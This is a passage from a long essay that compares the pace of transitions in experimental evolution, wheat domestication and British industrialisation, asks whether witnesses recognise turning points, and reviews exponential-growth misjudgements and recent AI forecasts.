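Baker's yeast may have evolved multicellularity more easily because, as a fungus, it probably has multicellular ancestors, whereas the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* has none. Herron, Borin and colleagues (2019), in *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, kept five populations of the alga with *Paramecium*, a single-celled predator that filters its food from the water and can't swallow large prey. After 50 weekly transfers, or about 750 generations, two of the five populations contained clusters, while the populations without predators had none. Some strains commonly formed groups of eight cells. The strains kept their traits through four years in the laboratory without predators, so the change was genetic. In a test with another predator, a tiny animal called a rotifer, single-celled strains suffered about 2.5 times as much predation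 as clustered ones.

Predation is a more natural pressure than a centrifuge, and the slower, less reliable outcome is probably closer to what happens in the wild. Results from other experiments vary widely. Herron and colleagues note that selection for fast settling produced clusters in only one of ten populations of the same alga, while a different predator produced them in about 70% of populations of another alga, *Chlorella*, reportedly within 100 generations. They also acknowledge that there must have been many microbial experiments in which multicellularity never evolved. But according to *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, all ten populations of a dairy yeast about 100 million years removed from baker's yeast evolved clusters by the tenth daily round of settling selection.

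The founding *Chlamydomonas* population, too, probably already had the necessary genes, because ordinary strains form temporary clumps when certain predators are around. Evolution seems to have made this temporary response permanent. The experiment is another example of a first step, and it took up to a year. Since the count comes from the end of the experiment, it doesn't show which day, or even which month, the first lasting cluster appeared.

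### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day since then, with a few interruptions, researchers have moved a hundredth of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose and much more citrate. *E. coli* can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, calls this inability a defining trait of the species. A mutant that could eat citrate would have a large supply of food almost to itself.

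For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve *E. coli* populations produced a variant that could use citrate, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) report in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* that one population did so by generation 31,500, after about 15 years. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) point out in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that it was still the only one after 30 years.

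Blount and colleagues tested whether this was just a lucky mutation by thawing bacteria from different points in that population's history and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among more than eight trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among another nine trillion from the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations did produce some, though still rarely. Some change by about generation 20,000 had made the trait easier to evolve.

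A 2012 follow-up study by Blount and others divided the process into three stages. The first, potentiation, made the new trait possible or useful. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, the population had adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product of its own metabolism, and this seems to have made access to citrate, previously harmful, slightly beneficial. In the second stage, actualisation, a cell accidentally duplicated a stretch of DNA. This placed a copy of citT, the gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, beside a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The new citrate users grew very slowly. In the third stage, refinement, further mutations improved their ability to use citrate.

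Refinement was uneven. Citrate users made up 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500 and 19% a thousand generations later, according to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*. They then almost disappeared before a stronger variant took over around generation 33,000. The takeover lasted little more than a hundred generations, or under three weeks. The population grew several-fold and the flask turned cloudy. Citrate was still a difficult food for *E. coli*. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, grew citrate users for another 2,500 generations and found rapid adaptation, but also many dying cells.

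The duplication took less than a day, and the later success depended on it, but it would have achieved little without thousands of generations of changes before it and about 2,000 afterwards. The cloudy flask was also the closest anyone came in these experiments to seeing a big change from one day to the next. When researchers noticed it in January 2003, they suspected contamination, and they needed years to work out what had happened. Citrate use is not a major transition, because it is a new way of feeding for the same kind of organism.

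### Does direct selection make the wait shorter?

In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich produced citrate-eating *E. coli* far sooner than Lenski had. They fed the bacteria citrate and little or no other food, so any cell that could use citrate had an enormous advantage. They isolated 46 independent mutants. The first mutations that allowed growth on citrate appeared in as few as 12 generations, and further improvements within 100. The changes involved citT and dctA, a second transporter gene that had also been important in Lenski's population. The researchers concluded that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's conditions, not a sign of a unique evolutionary event, and that no new gene function had evolved.

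Lenski accepted the experimental results but disputed their interpretation. His claim that history mattered applied to populations living mainly on glucose, and eleven of them still lacked the trait after the same treatment. The replay experiments also compared bacteria from earlier and later generations under the same conditions, and those from later generations were more likely to evolve the trait. Faster evolution under different conditions does not explain that difference.

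The two sets of results are compatible. Lenski's flasks receive fresh glucose every day, so a mutant that grows weakly on citrate gains little and can lose to a neighbour with a mutation that improves growth on glucose. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* explains that such competing mutations became rarer as the population adapted, which helped the first weak citrate users survive. When citrate is nearly the only food, even a weak citrate user has an advantage. The choice of strain also matters. Lenski used strain B, which needs a mutation in the control of dctA as well as one that switches on citT. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* explains that K-12, another common laboratory strain that the 2016 team used alongside B, can already switch on dctA.

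Going from 31,500 generations to 12 is a reduction of more than 2,000-fold. The saving in calendar time was smaller, because bacteria with hardly any usable food divide slowly, whereas those in Lenski's flasks go through 12 generations in about two days. Still, direct selection clearly shortened the wait for a rare trait by a great deal. (Paul Christiano's argument about human evolution depends on a similar difference between what selection favours directly and what it produces as a by-product.)

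Direct selection could not replace missing parts, however. When the 2016 team deleted citT, the gene for the citrate transporter, they never obtained bacteria that could use citrate. Direct selection was fast because *E. coli* already had a working transporter that it used only without oxygen, just as yeast could form snowflake-shaped clusters by losing one gene. These experiments don't show how long it would take to evolve such a transporter from scratch.

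### Two changes that nobody selected for

In 1966, the biologist Kwang Jeon found that bacteria had infected some of the amoebae in his laboratory. Each infected amoeba contained tens of thousands of bacteria, and many of the amoebae died. Jeon kept the survivors alive, and within a few years they could no longer live without the bacteria. To show this, he moved the nucleus of a long-infected amoeba into an uninfected one whose own nucleus he had removed. The combined cell died unless he also supplied the bacteria.

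This is the closest anyone has come to watching the origin of mitochondria, and it happened by accident. When an infected amoeba divides, both daughters inherit the bacteria. Ratcliff and colleagues observe that only partners inherited this way have ever become part of a new kind of organism. But dependence is an early stage, well short of the gene transfer that made plastids part of their host, and Jeon's bacteria remained recognisable bacteria. The infection itself may have taken only days, but Jeon did not see it begin, and similar infections usually end with the host dying or getting rid of the bacteria. The years that followed show how fast dependence can evolve in a laboratory where someone cares for the sick amoebae.

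The fastest well-documented case outside the laboratory is the origin of a new line of finches on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. In 1981 a large male arrived from Española, more than 100 kilometres away, and bred with a local finch of a different species. Sangeet Lamichhaney and colleagues, including Peter and Rosemary Grant, reported in 2018 that the descendants bred only with one another from the second generation onward. Reproductive isolation took three generations, although it usually takes hundreds. The males sang the newcomer's song, which differed from the local ones, and the birds' size and beaks also set them apart.

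Three finch generations take many years, and the result was another finch rather than a new kind of organism. The line was also small and inbred, and a drought once reduced it to a brother and a sister, so it could easily have died out. The decisive event, the male's arrival on the island, did happen within a day or so, and the Grants have a dated record of him from that year because they were catching and measuring the island's finches. But they could not have known then what would follow. Other strays had reached Daphne Major and left no lineage, and it took decades of following this bird's descendants, and finally DNA evidence, to show that he had founded a separate line.

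## The farming and industrial transitions, as measured and as people saw them

The first farmers sowed and harvested wild cereals until the plants could no longer survive without people. This was selection, as in the experiments with yeast and bacteria, but nobody designed it or froze any samples. Archaeologists have reconstructed the change from charred plant remains, and economic historians have reconstructed Britain's industrial growth from trade records, censuses and prices. Unlike the first farmers, people who lived through industrialization left written accounts, so we can compare what they thought was happening with what was happening.

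### How quickly wild wheat could have become a crop

Wild wheat and barley scatter their own seed. As an ear ripens, its central stem breaks up from the top down, and arrow-shaped pieces holding the grain drop and work their way into the soil. In a rare mutant, the stem stays whole. This mutant leaves almost no offspring in the wild, because animals eat its grain before it reaches the soil. It does better than normal plants in a field, because a farmer who cuts nearly ripe ears gets all of the mutant's grain but loses much of the normal plants' grain to the ground. If the farmer sows part of the harvest the next year, mutants become more common, whether or not anyone notices them.

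In 1990, two researchers in Britain, Hillman and Davies, calculated how long this would take. *Proporcions de domesticació mesurables en blats i ordis silvestres en conreus primitius*, the Catalan version of their study, describes how they harvested wild einkorn, an early kind of wheat, in Turkey. Whether they cut the plants with sickles or pulled them up, they recovered only 40 to 45% of the grain, compared with 100% for the non-shattering type.

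Wheat nearly always fertilises itself, so mutants breed true and the arithmetic is short. If a farmer brings in 40% of the wild-type grain and all of the mutant grain, the ratio of mutants to wild-type plants grows 2.5-fold a year. Starting from one mutant in two million plants, about the frequency Hillman and Davies assumed, mutants make up 99% of the crop after 21 years. Their computer model gave much the same result:

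| Share of wild-type grain recovered | Yearly growth in the ratio of mutants to wild type | Years until 99% are mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5-fold | about 20 |
| 70% | 1.43-fold | 53 |
| 90% | 1.11-fold | 180 |
| 95% | 1.05-fold | 360 |

Hillman and Davies suspected that 20 years was too short, because farmers had good reasons to cut the crop early, when less of it had fallen. They gave an overall range of 20 to 200 years. Waiting for the first mutant would have added little time. One or two hectares of wheat hold two to four million plants, so a mutant could appear in a single season, and even a tenth of a hectare would probably produce one within 20 years.

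They expected archaeologists to have little chance of catching such a short change in progress. A village would leave wild wheat in one layer and domestic wheat in the next, and nobody could tell whether its farmers had domesticated the crop themselves or got the seed elsewhere.

### Why it took thousands of years

Researchers can easily see the change in ancient wheat because a wild ear shatters into pieces with smooth scars, while threshing a domestic ear leaves rough ones. In *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?*, Tanno and Willcox (2006) counted the two types among 804 fragments from four ancient villages in Turkey and Syria. According to Science News' *Early farmers took time to tame wheat*, the oldest village, first inhabited about 10,200 years ago, had no domestic wheat. One from 9,250 years ago had a little, and two later villages had progressively more. Shattering wheat was still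 common in fields about 7,500 years ago, some 2,000 years after the domestic form appeared.

Later counts agree. *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication* (Fuller, Denham and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the change to non-shattering cereals took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years. *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication* (Allaby, Stevens and colleagues, 2017) puts it at about 3,000 years for wheat and barley, and *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River* puts it at almost 5,000 years for rice in China.

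If the mutants' share took 3,000 years to rise from one in two million to 99%, the ratio of mutants to wild-type plants grew by only about 0.6% a year. The share rose fastest around 50%, but even then a farmer working the same land for 30 years would have seen it go from 50% to about 55%.

The gap between 200 years and 3,000 probably comes from the model's conditions. The model assumes farmers sowed new ground every year and took seed only from the previous year's new ground. On old ground, wild-type grain that had fallen during the harvest would sprout and cancel much of the mutants' advantage. The harvesting method matters too. Many hunter-gatherers beat ripe ears so that the loose grain falls into a basket, which leaves the mutants' grain behind. Hillman and Davies thought a crop harvested this way would stay wild indefinitely. Weather could also remove the advantage. In one wet Welsh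 summer, their wild einkorn didn't shatter however they harvested it.

Early farmers may rarely have met all these conditions at once. Allaby and colleagues suggest that they left fields fallow, varied how they harvested, and added wild grain to their stores. Rice growers also had plenty of wild food nearby and little reason to farm intensively. Fuller and colleagues report a case that fits this explanation. On Cyprus, which was isolated from the mainland's wild einkorn, the grain size of cultivated einkorn increased about ten times as fast as on the mainland. A small founding population could also have caused this, and the finding concerns grain size, not whether the ear shatters.

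Grain size is a less reliable sign of domestication than it once seemed. In *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) studied two sites in southern Jordan and found that larger barley grains had generally grown with more water. Some of the increase in size was therefore a response to growing conditions, not genetic change. They argue that early cultivation differed from later farming and did not involve regular ploughing or digging. If so, it was unlikely to meet the model's conditions. One of their sites, el-Hemmeh, had wild cereals from before 8700 BC and domestic ones from after 7500 BC, but no remains from between those dates, which is the kind of record Hillman and Davies predicted.

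Some researchers still think domestication was quick. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, point out that emmer, another early wheat, has two copies of the gene that makes ears shatter. If only one copy is mutated, the top of the ear shatters and the bottom doesn't, so a single plant can leave both kinds of scar. The mix of scars in a village's rubbish would then depend partly on whether people harvested before or after the tops had fallen. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the proportions can't show how long domestication took.

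This is a serious problem for any single count of emmer. It explains the whole pattern less well, because changes in harvest time would push the proportions both up and down, whereas they rose over thousands of years in wheat, barley and rice. Whitlam and colleagues describe slow domestication as widely accepted.

The long averages could also hide quick local changes. No known site was inhabited throughout the process, so for wheat and barley Allaby and colleagues had to combine data from villages scattered over about 3.5 million square kilometres. If one village had domesticated its wheat in 30 years and its neighbours had taken up the seed slowly, the combined record might look gradual. But at Tianluoshan, a single site in China where people lived for 300 to 400 years, the share of domestic rice also rose gradually. Allaby and colleagues found that the strength of selection varied. In rice,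 the mutants' advantage rose from around 0.1% a generation before 5500 BC to more than 0.3% between 5000 and 4500 BC. Domestication had sped up, but it was still far too slow for anyone to have noticed.

### From domestic crops to farming economies

People had domestic crops long before they had farming economies. Fuller and colleagues note that people in eastern North America had domesticated several seed crops by 4,000 years ago, but relied more on wild nuts for about another 2,000 years. In Mexico's Balsas region, people were processing domestic maize 8,700 years ago, and the first signs that they were clearing land for it date from 7,600 years ago. If the transition ends when farming accounts for most further growth, it took even longer than the changes in the plants.

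Farming spread slowly as well. In 1971, Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza compared the dates of early farming sites and estimated that farming advanced across Europe at about a kilometre a year. It took nearly 3,000 years to get from Greece to Scotland. The yearly rate is an average over stops and starts. Farmers spread from Hungary to the area around Paris within about 500 years, then took roughly another thousand years to reach Britain and Scandinavia.

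Ancient DNA indicates that much of this spread came from farming families moving into new areas. A group of hunter-gatherers may therefore have met its first farmers on a particular day and seen its valley change a great deal within a generation. The arrival was sudden for the hunter-gatherers, but the farmers brought crops, animals and skills that had taken thousands of years to develop elsewhere. The hunter-gatherers left no written account of it.

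### How fast British output grew

Historians traditionally date Britain's industrial revolution to about 1760 to 1840. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates for the whole British economy and found a marked acceleration after 1785. Nicholas Crafts recalculated the figures in 1985, and most of the acceleration disappeared. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, compares the two sets of estimates for 1760 to 1831. Output per head rose by 87% according to Deane and Cole, but by only 29% according to Crafts. As yearly rates, the old and new estimates are:

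| Measure | Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per head, 1760–1831 | Deane and Cole | 0.88% | 79 years | 9% |
| Output per head, 1760–1831 | Crafts | 0.36% | 193 years | 4% |
| Total output, 1780–1801 | Deane and Cole | 2.06% | 34 years | 23% |
| Total output, 1780–1801 | Crafts | 1.32% | 53 years | 14% |
| Total output, 1801–1831 | Deane and Cole | 3.06% | 23 years | 35% |
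| Total output, 1801–1831 | Crafts | 1.97% | 36 years | 22% |

Total output grew much faster than output per head because the population was growing quickly.

One reason for the revision was the weight given to cotton, which started as a small industry and grew very fast. If an index of industrial output gives such an industry too much weight in the early years, it can dominate the index. Crafts and Knick Harley gave cotton a smaller weight, and in 1992 they defended their lower growth estimates against historians who thought the two had overlooked real changes in technology and work. In 2015, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published new estimates going back to 1270, which also showed output per head growing by well under 1% a year in the late eighteenth century.

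If Britain's economy grew more slowly up to the mid-nineteenth century than historians had thought, it must also have started out larger, because estimates of its size at that point have hardly changed. Wrigley calculates that output in 1760 was about 60% higher than Deane and Cole had supposed. Britain must therefore have gained much of its lead over its neighbours before the industrial revolution.

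Suppose a worker earned ten shillings a week, and wages kept pace with output per head. After ten years, the same job would have paid about ten shillings and fourpence at Crafts's rate, or ten shillings and elevenpence at Deane and Cole's. A bad harvest could raise the price of bread by a far larger percentage in a single year. Even at Deane and Cole's higher rate, a worker could hardly have distinguished the trend from ordinary good and bad years.

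Someone in the cotton trade, though, would have seen rapid change. Crafts estimated that cotton output grew by nearly 13% a year in the 1780s, a rate that doubles output in under six years. Spinning machines took over work that women across the country had done by hand at home, and mills appeared in valleys that had never had one. Other trades changed much less. Riello and O'Brien (2004) note in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution* that people in many occupations still used tools similar to those of Tudor times.

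A fast-growing industry takes a long time to have much effect on the growth of the whole economy. Wrigley cites a calculation by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, in which a modern sector makes up 10% of the economy and grows by 4% a year while the rest grows by 1%. The whole economy then grows by 1.3% a year at first. The modern sector takes 74 years to match the traditional one in size, and even then overall growth is only 2.5%.

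Wrigley thinks there was an industrial revolution even though growth barely sped up at first, and that output per head is a poor measure of it. In earlier centuries, rapid population growth usually pushed living standards down. By the early nineteenth century, England's population was growing fast enough to double in just over 40 years, yet output per head still rose a little. On this view, it is remarkable that growth did not slow down. Wrigley dates the clear acceleration to the middle decades of the nineteenth century.

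Energy use shows the change better. Coal supplied about 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, about half in the first decade of the 1700s and 92% in the 1850s, according to figures Wrigley later published on VoxEU. Coal use per head roughly doubled every half-century, without any obvious jump. Steam engines, which turned heat from coal into motion, also developed slowly. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than half a century before James Watt's improved version. The transition took generations, whether we measure it by energy or by output. Robin Hanson's growth modes summarise the same kind of history with fitted curves.

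### Why Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected growth to stop

The leading economists of the time were confident that growth could not last. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that a country could acquire its "full complement of riches", after which wages and profits would probably both be very low. He thought Holland was close to this point and England was some way behind. His evidence was that the Dutch government could borrow at 2% and the English government at 3%. He took the lower Dutch rate as a sign that good investments were running out.

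Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that an unchecked population would keep doubling, while the food supply could at best grow by a fixed amount with each doubling. David Ricardo explained in 1817 why more workers and more investment would not solve the problem. A growing population has to farm poorer land or work the good land harder, and either way each extra worker adds less food than the last. Ricardo thought wages and profits would fall permanently because of "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land".

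The argument applied to much more than food, because nearly everything people made also came from the land. Wool, leather and timber competed with grain for space, and horses needed pasture. Even metals depended on woodland, since smelting used charcoal. Wrigley estimates that Britain's plants could capture at most the energy of about 40 million tons of coal a year, and people could use only part of that. Making iron with charcoal on the mid-nineteenth-century scale would have required covering the entire country with trees.

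For an economy that lived off each year's plant growth, this reasoning was sound. It also had a recent precedent in the Dutch, who had been ahead of England in almost every respect. In the 1670s, only about 40% of Dutch workers were in farming, a level England did not reach until about 1800. Dutch growth then faltered, and the share of people living in towns fell from 34% in 1700 to 30% in 1800. Smith was judging England by the most similar country available, and until then the comparison had worked well.

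Coal, which stores the plant growth of millions of years, made England different by letting its economy use far more energy without needing more land. British mines produced more than 20 million tons a year by the early nineteenth century and 287 million in 1913, about seven times the most that plants could have supplied. London had burned coal for generations, but until the steam engine improved, coal was mainly a cheap source of heat, and farms and transport still depended on muscle. Nobody had added up the country's energy use, so the economists could not see how much less it already relied on land for energy.

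Growth was not accelerating when Smith wrote, either. Crafts estimates that output per head grew by 0.01% a year between 1760 and 1780. Between 1780 and 1801 it grew by 0.35% a year, about the same as in the first half of the century, so Malthus could not have seen a new trend in it. By 1817 Ricardo had somewhat more evidence, after years of rapid growth in cotton and in the use of steam. Mill is the hardest to excuse, because in 1848, when railways crossed much of the country, he still worried that limited land would eventually hold back manufacturing as well as farming. But he was more hopeful than Ricardo, and his claim was about the long run, so a few good decades could not refute it.

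### What other people noticed

Riello and O'Brien surveyed what other people wrote at the time and concluded that very few educated Britons in the decades after 1815 thought they were living through a transformation that would matter to the whole world. They list Jane Austen, John Keats and William Wordsworth, as well as the economists, among the writers who seemed unaware of it. They also examined about 90 diaries and travel accounts by foreign visitors, mostly from 1815 to 1851, and acknowledge that this is not a representative sample.

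The visitors noticed the machinery, but few of them considered its overall significance. Alexis de Tocqueville described thirty or forty factories rising above Manchester, a traveller named Escher compared the chimneys to Egyptian obelisks, and the French feminist Flora Tristan was terrified by a 500-horsepower steam engine. The French economist Michel Chevalier complained that foreigners admired the ships and the forges without asking where the wealth had come from.

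Some people in Britain did see a larger change. Patrick Colquhoun, who wrote on trade and the police, and the mill owner Robert Owen had some sense by the mid-1810s that society was breaking with its past. The poet Robert Southey thought the factory system produced physical and moral harm in proportion to the wealth it created. Other authors celebrated Britain's growing industrial and technical lead. Wordsworth probably noticed the change too. *The Excursion* (1814) describes huge towns growing quickly out of poor hamlets, and its speaker has lived to see "a new and unforeseen creation" rise.

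What people saw depended a good deal on where they lived. England had 15 towns with more than 20,000 people in 1801 and 63 in 1851, with the new ones mainly in the North and Midlands. Large parts of the south and of Wales, Scotland and Ireland looked much as before. Most of the aristocracy lived in the country and spent part of the year in London or Bath, so they could go for years without seeing a mill town. The change was obvious to someone in Manchester, although they directly saw only their own town changing. The nearest thing to a change from one day to the next was the opening of a particular mill or railway line.

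These observers mostly noticed what they could have noticed at the time. Average incomes were changing too slowly to notice, and no one published figures for national output that would have revealed the trend. The faster changes were local, and many people who lived near them wrote about them. Almost nobody foresaw that growth would continue and spread, but in 1800 there was little evidence that it would.

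People at the time were plainly wrong about at least one large change. Before the first census in 1801, a significant minority of educated people believed that Britain's population was stagnant or falling, though England's had grown by about half since 1750. The census corrected this belief within a few years, which suggests that the mistake came more from missing statistics than from a refusal to look.

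The term "industrial revolution" caught on late, and foreigners used it before the British did. The French diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto used it in 1799, French and Belgian writers took it up in the 1820s and 1830s, and Friedrich Engels used it in the 1840s. Wrigley argues on VoxEU that Karl Marx's generation was the first to see clearly that output was rising fast and would probably keep rising. In Britain the term became common only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884, roughly a century after the industrial revolution began. By then, England had been mostly urban for more than thirty years.

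## Whether people recognise a turning point while it is happening

With better statistics, people in 1800 would have known that Britain's population was growing, but nobody in 1760 could have known from any statistics that the industrial revolution had just begun, because that depends on what happened over the next eighty years. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that some descriptions of an event depend on what happens later, and researchers have since tested a version of this idea on almost two million diplomatic cables. People can also misjudge changes they have already noticed, especially when growth speeds up.

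### Descriptions no witness could give

Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows about everything the moment it happens and writes it all down. In 1618 this chronicler would have recorded that Protestant nobles in Prague threw three Catholic officials out of a castle window. But the chronicler could not have written "the Thirty Years War begins", because nobody knew how long the fighting would last. Danto called such statements narrative sentences, which he defined as sentences that refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earlier one (quoted in *Danto's Dialectic*).

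The same problem arises in evolution. *What did Danto show?* cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that when a population splits in two, it takes many generations to find out whether the split produced a new species. When the Grants caught the stray finch on Daphne Major, they could not yet know whether it would give rise to one.

*What did Danto show?* accepts Danto's argument but gives it little practical importance, since everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait for the outcome. The essay also describes a second obstacle, lacking the right concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and missed the scored rocks and heaps of debris that a glacier had left all around them, because neither of them was thinking about glaciers.

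Under Danto's argument, witnesses can still measure the speed of a change. "The intelligence explosion began today" is a narrative sentence, so nobody could know it on the day. But a witness with good records could know that AI systems completed twice as many research tasks this week as last week, because that claim refers only to the past and present.

### What diplomats flagged and what historians chose

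Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, tested whether people can tell at the time what historians will later find important. They used 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, most of them about routine matters such as officials' travel plans. Decades later, historians chose 1,723 of the cables, about one in 1,100, for the official record of American foreign policy. To estimate how important each cable had seemed when it was written, the team scored it using 22 labels, such as its secrecy level and whether it was meant for the president or the secretary of state.

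Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. But in the full collection, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to be among the historians' choices. In a test on the cables from 1979, the score flagged 770, of which the historians had chosen only 17, and missed another 151 that they had chosen.

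The team then built a stand-in for Danto's chronicler, a machine learning model that could use the text of the cables as well as the labels. They trained it on historians' choices from the 1973–78 cables. It flagged 200 cables from 1979, of which 27 were correct, and missed 141 that historians had chosen. This may understate its ability, because 83 of its 173 false alarms dealt with the same subjects as its correct choices, and historians include only some of the cables on any subject. The misses are harder to explain away. The model gave one of its lowest scores to an unclassified administrative cable from a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. Historians now see that cable as marking an important moment in the history of gay rights.

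Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", although they call some of their results mixed support. They studied documents rather than large events, and officials clearly knew that the Iranian Revolution mattered. The labels also show how officials wanted a cable handled, not what they thought historians would say. Some events, such as the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, seemed historic at once and still do. The early steps of a transition are more like the hiring cable, as with the first snowflake yeast, which was one odd cluster in a tube full of cells.

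### How later accounts distort the pace

In "The Invisibility of Revolutions", a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962, third edition 1996), Kuhn argued that textbooks hide scientific revolutions. After scientists adopt a new framework, they rewrite their textbooks to teach it and mention earlier scientists mainly for work that contributed to today's problems, so the history looks like a steady accumulation of facts. According to LitCharts' study guide to the book, Kuhn thought popular science and the philosophy of science had the same effect. One of Kuhn's examples is Isaac Newton, who credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes the distance an object falls grow with the square of the time. Galileo had found the mathematical pattern but said little about forces. Newton's account makes it look as if both were working on the same question,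 which hides the fact that the question had changed.

The opposite distortion is to compress a long change into a single date. Kuhn also described this, using the discovery of oxygen as an example. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 but took it for a gas he already knew, and later for unusually pure air. By about 1777, Antoine Lavoisier had concluded that it was a distinct component of air. Saying that oxygen was discovered in 1774 makes several years of work by at least two people sound like one act.

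Textbooks that present a change as gradual and famous dates that make it look sudden are therefore both weak evidence of how fast it happened. The textbooks may be partly right, though, because historians who have studied laboratories and teaching in detail since Kuhn have found less abrupt change than he described.

### Misjudging exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that went from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index was growing about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer was about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants guessed less than half of that. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that more data points didn't help, and that people typically continued such a series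 as if its exponent were less than a fifth of the true one. Someone who used exactly a fifth would predict only about 400 for the pollution index.

This experiment may exaggerate the bias. Nothing forces a pollution index to keep multiplying, and someone who sensibly expected it to level off would also have given a low answer. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, avoided the ambiguity by stating the growth rate. In March 2020 they asked 459 students at Swiss universities about an imaginary country with 974 infections, and told them not to use calculators. Each student saw one of four versions:

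| Growth as stated | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | How many cases in 30 days? | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | How many cases in 30 days? | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | How long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | How long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

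The median answer to the first question was much closer to simple addition than to compound growth, since adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day would give about 8,600 after 30 days. Students who knew that other people underestimate such growth still underestimated it themselves. But the typical student was exactly right when asked how long cases would take to reach a given number. Asking experts how capable AI will be in five years could therefore give quite a different impression of its pace from asking them when it will reach a given ability.

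Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases in their country on each of the previous five days. The participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They knew there was an epidemic, but they pictured cases rising by about the same number each day. In a second experiment, a three-sentence reminder that cases were doubling every three days reduced the error.

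The bias also affects slower growth. Econlib (2009) reports an experiment in which participants estimated how much an economy would grow in 25 years at 5% a year. The correct answer was 239%, and about nine in ten participants guessed too low, though experts did somewhat better. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* found that participants strongly overestimated how accurate their estimates were. One remedy is to invert the figures, for example by giving the land available per person instead of the number of people per square kilometre. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people made much smaller errors with falling series than with rising ones, although only about a quarter got the falling numbers right.

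### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. (Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).) AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

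| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
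| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a maths problem of the Millennium Prize kind | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The largest miss was in mathematics, where the researchers' December 2024 estimate was wrong by about 28 years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Forecasts of money and everyday use were much closer, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, was among the most accurate, with events moving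 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a faster trend that had started in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't realised that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test could be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. This second mistake is much like the students' error about infections, even though Todd follows AI closely.

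These misses are not independent, because one period of fast progress raises scores on every test at once. Earlier errors also went both ways. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and that AI systems reached that standard in 2025. But Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 check of 64 forecasting questions that found weak, inconclusive signs of a bias towards expecting too much.

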